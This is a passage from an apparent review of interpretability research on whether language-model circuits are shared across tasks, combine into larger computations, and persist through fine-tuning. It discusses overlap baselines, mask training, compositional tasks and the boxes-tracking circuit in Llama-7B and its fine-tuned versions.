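Component circuits were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own, although the tasks were as varied as addition and science questions. Neuron circuits were task-specific, but they varied widely between examples. In a typical example's circuit, only 3.9% of the neurons recurred in at least half of the examples. Only the two halves of ARC had neuron circuits that overlapped much, with an overlap index between 0.35 and 0.56 depending on the model.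 Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros left the pattern unchanged.

The average overlap of 0.56 is less striking when compared with a baseline matched by component type, and it combines very different models. In the two Gemma models, pairs of tasks scored between 0.62 and 1.00, but random circuits with the same mix of component types would score about 0.63. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average was about 0.35, roughly twice the matched baseline of 0.17. So there is real sharing in Llama, but much of the 0.56 average is due to EAP-IG selecting most of the MLP blocks in a small model.

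The near-zero gap needs careful interpretation, because zeroing 22 of a model's 26 MLP blocks would probably reduce accuracy to the floor on almost any task, whichever 22 were chosen. The random control set also can't match such a circuit, because only four MLP blocks remain outside it. RelP selected far fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, and the gap there rose to about 13 points, but it stayed within about a point of zero in the other three models. Some component circuits are therefore more specific than the average suggests.

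A gentler test by Li and Subramani avoids part of this problem. For each pair of tasks, they kept only the components that appeared in every example, then ablated the shared and the exclusive components separately. Removing the shared components reduced performance the most on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally reduced performance on the other tasks at least as much as on that one.

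Addition was the exception. Its exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks. MLP blocks may again explain the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for an addition problem contained all 28 MLP blocks, while circuits for the other tasks averaged 17 to 22. The components exclusive to addition therefore probably include several entire blocks that the other tasks need less. This would still be specialisation, but spread over tens of thousands of neurons.

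### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. If each circuit's MLP blocks had been chosen at random, only about three would have appeared in all six, so these blocks seem to matter for every task. Li and Subramani did not examine what the blocks compute, but they suggest general functions such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form.

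They did examine the other three components, which are attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink, in which a head attends mostly to a token that carries little information. Another attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the two names in the indirect object task, the true and false values in Boolean logic. The last divides its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt, and in multiple-choice tasks it favours the answer labels. Heads like these could take part in a circuit for almost any task, so sharing them is only weak evidence that two tasks share a method.

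This caution applies less to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between their two tasks, because they counted only heads and then checked the heads' roles by intervention.

### Smaller units and other methods

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits built from learned features are both consistent and specific in Gemma 2 2B, the only model for which they had such features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each ideally with one meaning. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the intact model's accuracy. They were only somewhat more consistent, with an average Reuse@50% of 17.3% against 9.4%, and most of that difference came from addition. For component circuits in the same model, the figure was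 at least 91%. Using a dictionary four times as large did not help. Features made the circuits about ten times smaller for the same effect.

The indirect object task shows why it is so hard to find small units that behave consistently across examples. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Yet ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The recurring features apparently encode the sentence template, while the features that select "Mary" differ from those that select another name. A researcher who keeps only the recurring features can therefore discard the ones that select the name.

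The choice of discovery method matters at least as much as the choice of units. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Differences between a published EAP-IG circuit for addition and a published RelP circuit for Boolean logic would therefore reflect the methods more than the tasks.

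*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. On a copying task in the Pythia models, the edges the two methods chose had an index between 0.28 and 0.60. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits solved 2% to 15% of the examples, while ACDC circuits of the same size solved 88% to 96%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges in these models to recover even half of the full model's accuracy. The methods therefore disagree partly because one found a working circuit at a given size and the other did not.

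### Is low specificity a fault?

Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism that circuits aren't specific. The criticism assumes that a model ought to have a separate circuit for each task. Training may instead favour general-purpose operations, such as finding an item in the prompt and binding it to a property, and a model could generalise to new tasks by applying these operations. In that case, low specificity would be a property of the model rather than a failure of the method, and the shared components would be worth studying for their own sake.

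The arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues gives this reply some support, since models whose numeral and English circuits overlapped more did better on sums in English words. Two details make the link more convincing. A circuit found on numeral problems that the model got wrong did not predict success in other formats, so not just any set of active neurons carries over. And once the researchers balanced the problems for accuracy, a circuit from any format could predict success in any other. The study also measured overlap at the level of neurons, where unrelated tasks share almost nothing, so even a modest overlap between formats is more informative than a much higher index between whole components.

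This supports reuse between formats of one task, but it does not show that the MLP blocks common to addition and science questions perform the same operation in both. Each task could use different neurons among the thousands in a block, and the neuron circuits suggest that they largely do.

### The same heads under different instructions

Testing whether a shared head does the same thing in two tasks requires changing the task while keeping everything else fixed. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, did this with prompts that state whether a small network has links from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. Under one instruction, the model has to determine whether there is a path from A through B to C, and under another, whether A links directly to C. The correct answer can differ between the instructions even though the facts are identical.

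They chose three attention heads in each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, shifted one head's output by a fixed amount, and measured the response in later heads. The responses depended on the instruction. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when the question changed from the path to the direct link, the first head's effect on the third more than doubled, while its effect on the second fell to nearly zero and changed sign.

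A second experiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, left even the instruction unchanged. The prompt asked about fact 1, but the researchers added a vector to the model's early activations equal to the average difference between prompts asking about fact 2 and prompts asking about fact 1. Both models then answered about fact 2 instead. They switched answers on all 512 prompts where the two facts had different answers, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random vectors changed none of the answers. After the edit, the same two heads that had responded mostly to fact 1 responded mostly to fact 2. In Gemma, the second fact's share of the later head's response rose by 97 percentage points.

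Whether the head has changed its role depends on how one describes the role. A head that carries forward "whichever fact the question asks about" does the same job before and after the edit, and only its input differs. Mover heads similarly copy names in one task and colours in another. The evidence that a head's *effect* changes is harder to explain this way. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one, using either the relationship they had measured in the current state of the model or an average of the relationships before and after the edit. Using the current state instead of the average reduced the error by 54% in Gemma, but by only 5% in Qwen. Neither head was a major cause of the switch, since restoring either one to its output from before the edit undid less than 2% of the change in the answer.

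These results are evidence against treating a head as a fixed part with one function that any task can use. Two tasks can share a head but differ in what it reads and what happens to its output. Measuring only which heads matter does not reveal this difference.

### Different circuits for one computation

The opposite error is to take different circuits as evidence of different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this inference with a copying task, in which a model sees random words, such as A B C D, and later A B C again, and must answer D. There were five conditions: four used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth used a mixture. The rule is the same in every condition, so the circuits should be too. The study extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 in all.

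Nearly all of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words was noise in the extraction. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average index of 0.37 over their edges, but two circuits from the *same* band, extracted from different samples of words, had an index of only 0.39. Just 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.

The study then tested whether the differences between circuits affected how they worked. Adding the edges found only in one band's circuits to the edges common to all conditions helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of what the common edges had left unexplained. The study also moved activations from a text in one band into a text in another. The model then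 gave the first text's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as when both texts came from the same band.

To check that such tests would not find everything interchangeable, the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under one rule, and the parts found only for one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect when a model uses two separate mechanisms.

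The study also found that a circuit's score depends on whether the test keeps only the circuit's exact edges or, as in most earlier work, all the outgoing edges of its components. In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions scored 85 percentage points higher on the second, looser test. Two tasks could share all their components and still depend on different connections between them, and the looser test would not detect the difference.

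### Little overlap, but compatible activations

The copying study really involved only one task. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) asked whether circuits for different tasks can be compatible even when they overlap little. Their tasks involve moving one or two steps forwards or backwards around a cycle, such as the months, the weekdays or clock positions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found a sparse set of MLP neurons in one layer for each of seven such tasks. The median index between two sets was 0.122.

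To test whether the weekday neurons could help with months, researchers ran a question about months with those neurons set to zero, then replaced the zeros with the neurons' activations from a weekday question at a similar point in its cycle. The restoration score measures how much this recovers of the right answer's lost lead over the best wrong answer, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all. Averaged over 42 ordered pairs of tasks, the score was 0.651 higher when both questions asked for the same shift, such as two steps forward, than when they asked for different shifts.

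The wrong-shift comparison is the best feature of the design because both donors come from the same neurons in the same task, so the difference must come largely from the operation they performed. This comparison is stronger evidence of a common operation than any overlap score could be.

It also suggests that the overlap of 0.122 is an underestimate. Zeroing the weekday neurons would affect a question about months only if the model used them there too, and the analysis includes only cases in which zeroing them had a measurable effect. The search evidently left them out of the month circuit because other neurons were enough. The evidence is limited, though, because only three of the seven neuron sets still met the study's standard of sufficiency on new prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B provided too few usable cases for the main analysis. Desai and Pendharkar also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026),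 who found a set of 28 MLP neurons in that Llama model that performs addition for several cyclic tasks. It is unclear whether the results differ because of the models or because of the searches.

### What would show reuse

A claim of reuse first requires showing that two circuits overlap more than chance would predict for circuits of the same size and mix of components. Both circuits should be extracted with the same method at the same granularity, and the study should report how much repeated extractions for a single task differ. An overlap index of 0.37 between two tasks is low if repeated extractions for one task overlap at 0.9, but if they overlap at only 0.39, it is close to the overlap expected for the same task.

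The shared units must also matter more to the two tasks than to unrelated ones. Without a third task, a researcher can't tell a joint mechanism for addition and subtraction from an attention sink. For this comparison, accuracy after the ablation should be well above zero or chance, so that a difference between tasks can show.

A stricter test is to choose the units on one task and test them on the other without searching again. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of symbols. They selected the heads by how much they contributed to the effect of changing the count of two letters on the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model sixteen short reports, each saying that an item was open or that it was closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than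 the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for eight heads chosen using the reports themselves.

Even this doesn't establish which computation the tasks share. Li and colleagues point out that the heads might weigh evidence in both tasks or merely help write "yes" or "no" in both. Another of their results makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. A set of heads chosen with one pair of answer words removed 77% of the effect of the letter count when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog", although the symbol strings followed the same design.

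An intervention with a specific prediction separates these explanations. The researcher moves an activation from one task to the other and states beforehand how the answer should change, and how it should not change if the activation comes from the wrong operation. Desai and Pendharkar do this by comparing shifts, and Merullo and colleagues do it in a different way by redirecting the inhibition heads. Low overlap can't replace such a test either, because a search may pick different parts of one mechanism for each task. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning need the same kind of test, as do attempts to use circuits to choose which weights to train.

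## Do circuits for simple operations combine into circuits for complex ones?

A model with one circuit for naming a film's director and another for giving a director's birth year could in principle give the birth year of a film's director by running the two in sequence. If models generally worked this way, fine-tuning could teach a new task just by connecting existing circuits.

The idea that simple circuits combine into complex ones involves two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a model trained on a compound task contains a distinct subnetwork for each part of the task. The other is that circuits found separately can be joined to do something new. The first could be true without the second, because a model might have separable parts that work only in the arrangement it was trained on.

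### Learning which weights a task needs

The main studies of these claims find subnetworks by training a mask. Researchers freeze a trained network and give every weight a switch that either keeps the weight or sets it to zero. They then train the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight kept. The weights still switched on at the end form the subnetwork for that part.

Gradient descent can't train a switch that is only ever on or off, because a small change in its setting has no effect. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, therefore start with soft switches and gradually harden them. Each weight wᵢ gets a trainable number sᵢ, and training minimises

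L(w · σ(βs)) + λ Σᵢ σ(βsᵢ),

where L is the loss on the chosen part of the task, λ sets the penalty for size, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β rises during training. If sᵢ is 0.05, the switch stands at 0.51 when β is 1 but above 0.9999 when β is 200. If sᵢ is −0.05, it goes from 0.49 to nearly zero. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used an earlier variant in which each switch is on or off at random, with a probability that the training adjusts.

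The switches have to end fully on or fully off, since a switch at 0.3 would rescale a weight, and the network might then compute something the original did not. But even on–off masks, trained over a network with *random* weights, can produce a subnetwork that does a task fairly well. Finding a subnetwork for a task is therefore weak evidence that the model used it, so the researcher also has to remove the subnetwork and see what the model can no longer do.

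### One operation learned twice

Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. They trained small feedforward networks and LSTMs (older networks that process input step by step) to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. The two operations used partly different weights. Their masks shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between, and with only the addition weights left, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input called for multiplication.

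In another experiment, networks learned a separate adder for each of two sums instead of reusing one. They received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. The ideal solution would be a single adder used twice, but the masks for the two sums hardly overlapped. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that the feedforward network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In the LSTM, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

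Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is moving the data. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, but the weights that move data also transform it. Learning addition again may be easier than learning to deliver the numbers unchanged.

Csordás and colleagues also tested an LSTM and a transformer on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must turn into "JUMP JUMP". After training each network on the full range of commands, they learned a mask using only examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words, although other verbs did. With only the weights that the mask kept, the networks did poorly on commands such as "jump twice". The researchers conclude that the networks had learned particular combinations instead of a general rule for "twice". That may be too strong, because the mask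 could also have removed weights that connect "jump" to a general rule, since its training examples didn't require them. In the LSTM, the most obvious loss was in the output layer, where the mask removed almost half of the weights for "JUMP".

### Inside and in contact

Lepori and colleagues looked for the parts of a compound rule within a neural network. In their Inside-Contact task, the network is given four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other *and* touches it, and the network must pick out the image that breaks this rule. It could use one detector for "inside" and another for "in contact", or compare each image with a learned template of the whole arrangement.

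To distinguish these possibilities, they trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" mattered, then tested the resulting subnetwork on two sets of examples. In the first set, the odd image had shapes that touched but were not inside one another. In the second, it had one shape inside the other without contact. A real "inside" detector should do well on the first set and badly on the second. Removing the detector from the full network should leave the network able to judge contact but not containment.

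Every subnetwork from the trained models passed the first half of this test, on average. But so did many subnetworks from untrained networks, which can't have learned any detectors. The ablation half was more discriminating:

| Network | Compound rule | Parts with a significant selective effect when removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | Inside and Contact | Neither |
| ResNet50 | Inside and Number | Both |
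| ResNet50 | Number and Contact | Contact only |
| BERT-Small (text) | Subject–verb agreement | Subject only |
| BERT-Small | Agreement of pronouns such as "himself" | Both |

Lepori and colleagues use the Inside-Contact task to explain the method, but the method failed on this task in ResNet50. Removing either subnetwork did not give results significantly different from those of untrained networks. Where the method succeeded, the parts could be quite distinct. In one ResNet50 trained on Inside and Number (how many shapes there are), three masks for "inside" had an overlap index of at least 0.96 in every layer, while the weights common to all "inside" masks and those common to all "number" masks had an index between 0.03 and 0.32.

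Lepori and colleagues' procedure somewhat favours finding modules. For each trained network, they chose mask settings, such as which layers to cover, to maximise the selective effect on validation examples of removing the subnetwork. They reused those settings for the untrained networks without searching again.

Pretraining made the modules more consistent in BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, but had no clear benefit in ResNet50. However, the pretraining was very different, since BERT-Small had learned from general text and the ResNet50 models only from the same synthetic shapes as in the tasks. The BERT-Small result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find modules in a pretrained model, because its pretraining text was not designed around the two parts of the rule.

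These results are compatible with the duplicated adder. Lepori and colleagues showed that some networks keep the parts of a rule separate, but they did not show that a network would reuse its "contact" detector in another rule.

### Joining circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) went further in *Circuit Compositions* by combining circuits. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on sequences of symbols. Given A B C D, "copy" returns A B C D, "echo" repeats the last symbol (A B C D D), "repeat" gives the whole sequence twice, "reverse" gives D C B A, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols (D B C A), and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end (B C D A). The other four operations join two sequences or delete one of them.

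Their masks apply to activations instead of weights. Turning a switch off applies mean ablation to one neuron, and the training minimises

cross-entropy(full model's output, circuit's output) + λ Σᵢ σ(βsᵢ).

The first term rewards a circuit for matching the full model, including its mistakes, and the second rewards it for being small. The method recovered every neuron in a test on tiny transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the right answer is known.

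The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and the other circuits contained most of it. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, and the repeat circuit did so with 90% accuracy. But the copy circuit couldn't do the other tasks, even though repeating a sequence is just copying it twice. This is roughly what one would expect if the model built more complex operations on top of copying.

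The circuits for reverse and shift don't fit this pattern. The reverse circuit never copied correctly, and the shift circuit did so only 16% of the time. Overlap was again a poor guide to function among the reverse, shift and swap circuits. They overlapped more with one another than most pairs did (an index of 0.36 to 0.42, against a typical 0.20 to 0.30), but were mostly poor at one another's tasks.

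Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. Some of these unions could do tasks that neither circuit could do alone:

| Circuits combined | Task tested | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap + reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
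| repeat + reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The striking result in the first row isn't composition in the usual sense, because repeating a sequence and then reversing it does not produce an echo. The full model had already learned to echo with 99.9% accuracy, and the union is a larger piece of that model than either circuit alone. Adding enough neurons would eventually restore the whole model, which can do all ten tasks. The union may therefore have recovered an existing ability by restoring enough of the neurons that ability needs. To show that the reverse circuit contributes something specific, one would have to compare the union with the repeat circuit plus as many randomly chosen neurons as the reverse circuit adds.

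The last two rows show that adding a second circuit can disrupt the first, so the circuits are not modules that can be combined without interference. Wang, Hu and colleagues have used a union of circuits for the more modest purpose of choosing which weights to train for two-step arithmetic.

### Merging 39 speech circuits

Interference should get worse as the number of circuits grows. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tested this in *CircuitTree* with HuBERT, a speech transformer. They found a separate circuit for detecting each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, then merged the vowel circuits into one module and the consonant circuits into another.

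A plain union of the circuits worked badly because some kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuits dominated the result, and because a weight that one circuit needed could harm another. Wei and colleagues scaled each circuit's masks according to their density to correct the imbalance. To limit the interference, they merged the masks one weight matrix or set of edges at a time, keeping each merge only if every detector's score stayed within 0.02 of its original value. They merged the circuits in pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. If a later merge failed for a matrix, the smaller groups kept the merged version they already had.

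Merging the circuits lowered accuracy only slightly. The vowel module identified 81.8% of vowels, compared with 82.3% for the separate circuits and 86.4% for the full HuBERT model. On syllables of one consonant and one vowel, the merged system transcribed 64.8% correctly, compared with an upper bound of 66.0% for circuits that shared nothing.

Wei and colleagues describe transcribing a syllable as a new capability because no single phoneme circuit can do it. But the circuits don't build on one another's results. A separate circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, two phoneme circuits each name a sound, and a fixed template puts the sounds in order. The researchers specified how to combine the circuits, and the unmerged circuits could do the task slightly better. The experiment does show that dozens of circuits can coexist in one network if someone checks each merger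 for damage.

Although 99.5% of the masks were shared by at least some of the phonemes, this doesn't show that the phonemes rely on the same computation. Masks counted as shared if the detectors still worked with a combined mask, and each detector could be using different weights within it. The scaling also changes the strength of the weights, and Csordás and colleagues used on–off masks to avoid this.

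### Do large language models use the intermediate step?

The string-operation model was trained on all ten operations and on combinations of them. Such data favours networks that keep the operations separable, so a model trained on ordinary text may not be organised in the same way.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied this question in pretrained models using 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, f turns a word into its antonym and g translates the antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, f gives a film's director and g gives the director's year of birth. The prompts contained ten solved examples that showed only the input and the final answer.

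A model that could do both steps separately could still fail to combine them. When Llama 3 3B got every step right separately, it failed on the combination in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Across four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before answering did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may well be lower in current ones. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also reports such failures in up to 18% of cases.

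Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how models get the right answer. This method converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores for words, as if that layer were the last. On the antonym task, Llama 3 3B showed a clear trace of the English antonym before the Spanish word. On the film task, it gave the right year without any detectable trace of the director. Even adding 10 and then doubling looked different from adding 100 and then doubling. In 82% of examples, the trace of the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent.

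The logit lens misses information in forms it can't read, so the lack of a trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the step. But a second decoding method gave similar results, and patching supported the distinction between examples with and without a trace. Khandelwal and Pavlick took an activation from a run that was translating a different word's antonym into German and inserted it into the Spanish task. This made the *Spanish* translation of that other antonym more likely, as expected if the activation carried the antonym itself and the model then translated it. Across tasks, patching had clearly different effects on the two groups of examples.

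Whether a model takes the direct route seems to depend on how it represents the task. If adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding closely approximates the answer's output vector, the model tends to show no intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across tasks in Llama 3 3B). Accuracy was only weakly related to the route (r² = 0.22), so a correct answer is little evidence that the model composed two circuits. Improving a model's circuit for naming directors might therefore not improve its answers about when they were born.

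### When a known fact can't serve as the second step

A model can also fail to combine facts because of where in the network a fact is available. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts, the equivalent of "A's teacher is B" and "B's brother is C". They also trained it on many two-step questions, such as who the brother of A's teacher is, but left 5% of the facts out of these questions.

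The model eventually learned to answer new two-step questions even if the *first* fact had never appeared in such a question, but it kept failing if the *second* fact had never appeared in one, although it had learned both facts.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to differences in which layers retrieve the fact. In a two-step question, the model has identified B by layer 5, so the later layers must retrieve B's brother. When the model is asked directly for B's brother, the early layers retrieve the answer and the later layers only convert it into an output. The later layers therefore don't learn to retrieve a fact when the model is trained on that fact alone. They learn to retrieve facts that appear as the second step in training questions, which is why those facts carry over to new questions.

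This is much like the duplicated adder. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it can reuse an operation across positions. But each layer has its own weights, so layer 6 can't reuse an operation learned in layer 2. The timing problem that Merullo and colleagues suspected in GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads is similar.

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by making the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so that the model passes through the same layers twice and can use the same weights for both steps. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose from near chance to 97%, or 84% if neither fact had appeared in a two-step question. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. An ordinary transformer may likewise be able to state a fact added by fine-tuning but not use it as the second step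 of an answer.

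## Does fine-tuning strengthen circuits that the model already has?

Most of the comparisons so far were between tasks in a single unchanged model. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions shows more directly whether training reuses old circuits. In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues wanted to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at a task about objects in boxes.

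### Seven boxes

Each prompt lists seven boxes with one object in each, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Nothing moves between the boxes, so the model only has to look up the right object. Guessing among the seven objects would succeed 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't just continue a repeated phrase.

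Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations shared by chatbot users. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic data with LoRA, and FLoat-7B was trained on the same data with full fine-tuning.

They first used path patching to find the circuit in Llama-7B. The search covered only attention heads, and all MLP blocks stayed active throughout. After removing heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, they had a circuit of 72 heads. (A head counts twice if it acts at two positions in the prompt.) The heads form four groups, which pass information along as follows:

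1. Five "structure reader" heads act where the list mentions Box F and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty "position detector" heads act where the question mentions Box F, and pick up what the structure readers collected.
3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry this information to the last word of the prompt.
4. Forty "value fetcher" heads, also at the last word, use it to attend to "apple" in the list and copy it to the output.

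Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, with every other head ablated:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (full) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

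Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the old circuit still works after fine-tuning. It also works better than before. Goat scores 16 points higher than Llama, and 7 of those points appear when only the old circuit's heads are running, although some of those 7 could come from changes in the MLP blocks. The other 9 points depend on heads outside the old circuit.

Even in Llama, the model also uses components outside the circuit. Ablating the value fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the full model still scored 0.19. Without the position transmitters, the circuit scored 0.02 and the full model 0.23. Other heads must be able to do part of the ablated heads' work.

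### What the heads carry

The same heads could do different things after fine-tuning, so Prakash and colleagues tested what information each group of heads carries. For example, one prompt might list a document, a pot and a cross, and ask about the first box. A second prompt lists other objects in other boxes and asks about the third box. The researchers patch some heads' outputs from the second prompt into the first. If those heads carry the *position* of the answer, the model should now say "cross", the third object in the first prompt. If they carry the *object*, it should name the object from the second prompt. Another pair of prompts tests for the box's label.

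To choose which heads to patch, they used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which learns a mask over the heads by minimising

L = −(logit of the predicted answer) + λ Σᵢ (1 − Wᵢ),

where Wᵢ is 1 if head i keeps its own output and 0 if it receives the patched one. The second term keeps the number of patched heads small. In Llama, all 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried its position. The structure readers carried none of the three kinds of information, and their function remains unknown.

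Patching these heads in the fine-tuned models had the same kinds of effect. The value fetchers retrieved the object more reliably than in Llama, with a 20% improvement in Goat. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama, and better in FLoat.

Further tests on Llama suggest that "position" means the pair's place in the list, not a count of words. Adding random text at the start of the prompt made little difference, but adding an extra box there made the patched heads point to the predicted object less often. Even in the most favourable of these tests, the model gave the predicted object only 38% of the time.

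Newer models don't rely on position alone. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 entries, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds the entry containing the word in the question, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer. A description combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that earlier positional accounts of seven-item lists, including that of Prakash and colleagues, predicted behaviour poorly. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have preserved Llama's use of position, but the original tests could have missed other changes in how it finds answers.

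### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP) to find where the improvement arises. They gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. Patching in only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to the level of Goat or FLoat. Patching in the position transmitters' outputs also raised Llama's accuracy substantially.

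The two models' activations must therefore be compatible, which was not guaranteed. But the value fetchers come last in the circuit and write the answer, so patching them is close to copying the answer. Their outputs would include any improvement made earlier in the network. The result for the position transmitters is more informative, because Llama's own value fetchers had to use the patched information.

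*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by copying weights instead of activations. The researchers put a single head's or neuron's fine-tuned weights into the base model and measure how much of an internal signal for following instructions this restores. The weights that helped create the signal were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on. Activation patching could make those middle heads look like the source of the improvement. Patching Goat's weights in the same way would show whether the value fetchers themselves had improved.

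A hybrid of two models can also behave unlike either of them. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 study of how fine-tuning changes the use of internal information, patched activations from a fine-tuned Apertus model into its base model. This lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. Patching in both directions helps detect such effects, but Prakash and colleagues patched only from the fine-tuned models into Llama.

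### The circuits also grew

A less often quoted result in the same paper complicates the claim that fine-tuning enhances what is already there. When Prakash and colleagues searched for new circuits in Goat and FLoat, each contained 175 heads:

| Group | Llama | Goat | Shared by Llama and Goat | FLoat | Shared by Llama and FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
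| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

Three quarters of Llama's circuit recurs in each fine-tuned model's circuit, but more than two thirds of each fine-tuned circuit is new. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components that do the same jobs as the old ones. Their masking experiments only partly support this, since they found positional information in 19 of Llama's 27 position detectors and transmitters, but in only 33 of Goat's 68. Many of the additional heads have no identified function.

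Some of the circuit's growth may also come from the search, because the researchers initially selected 90 heads in Llama but 200 in each arithmetic model, then removed unhelpful ones. Goat's circuit scored 0.77 when run in Llama, while Llama's own 72-head circuit and the full Llama model both scored 0.66. Replacing Llama's circuit with Goat's raised accuracy by 11 points in Llama and 8 in Goat. Apparently, either many of the "new" heads could already help before fine-tuning, or the larger circuit left out heads that were hurting Llama's performance.

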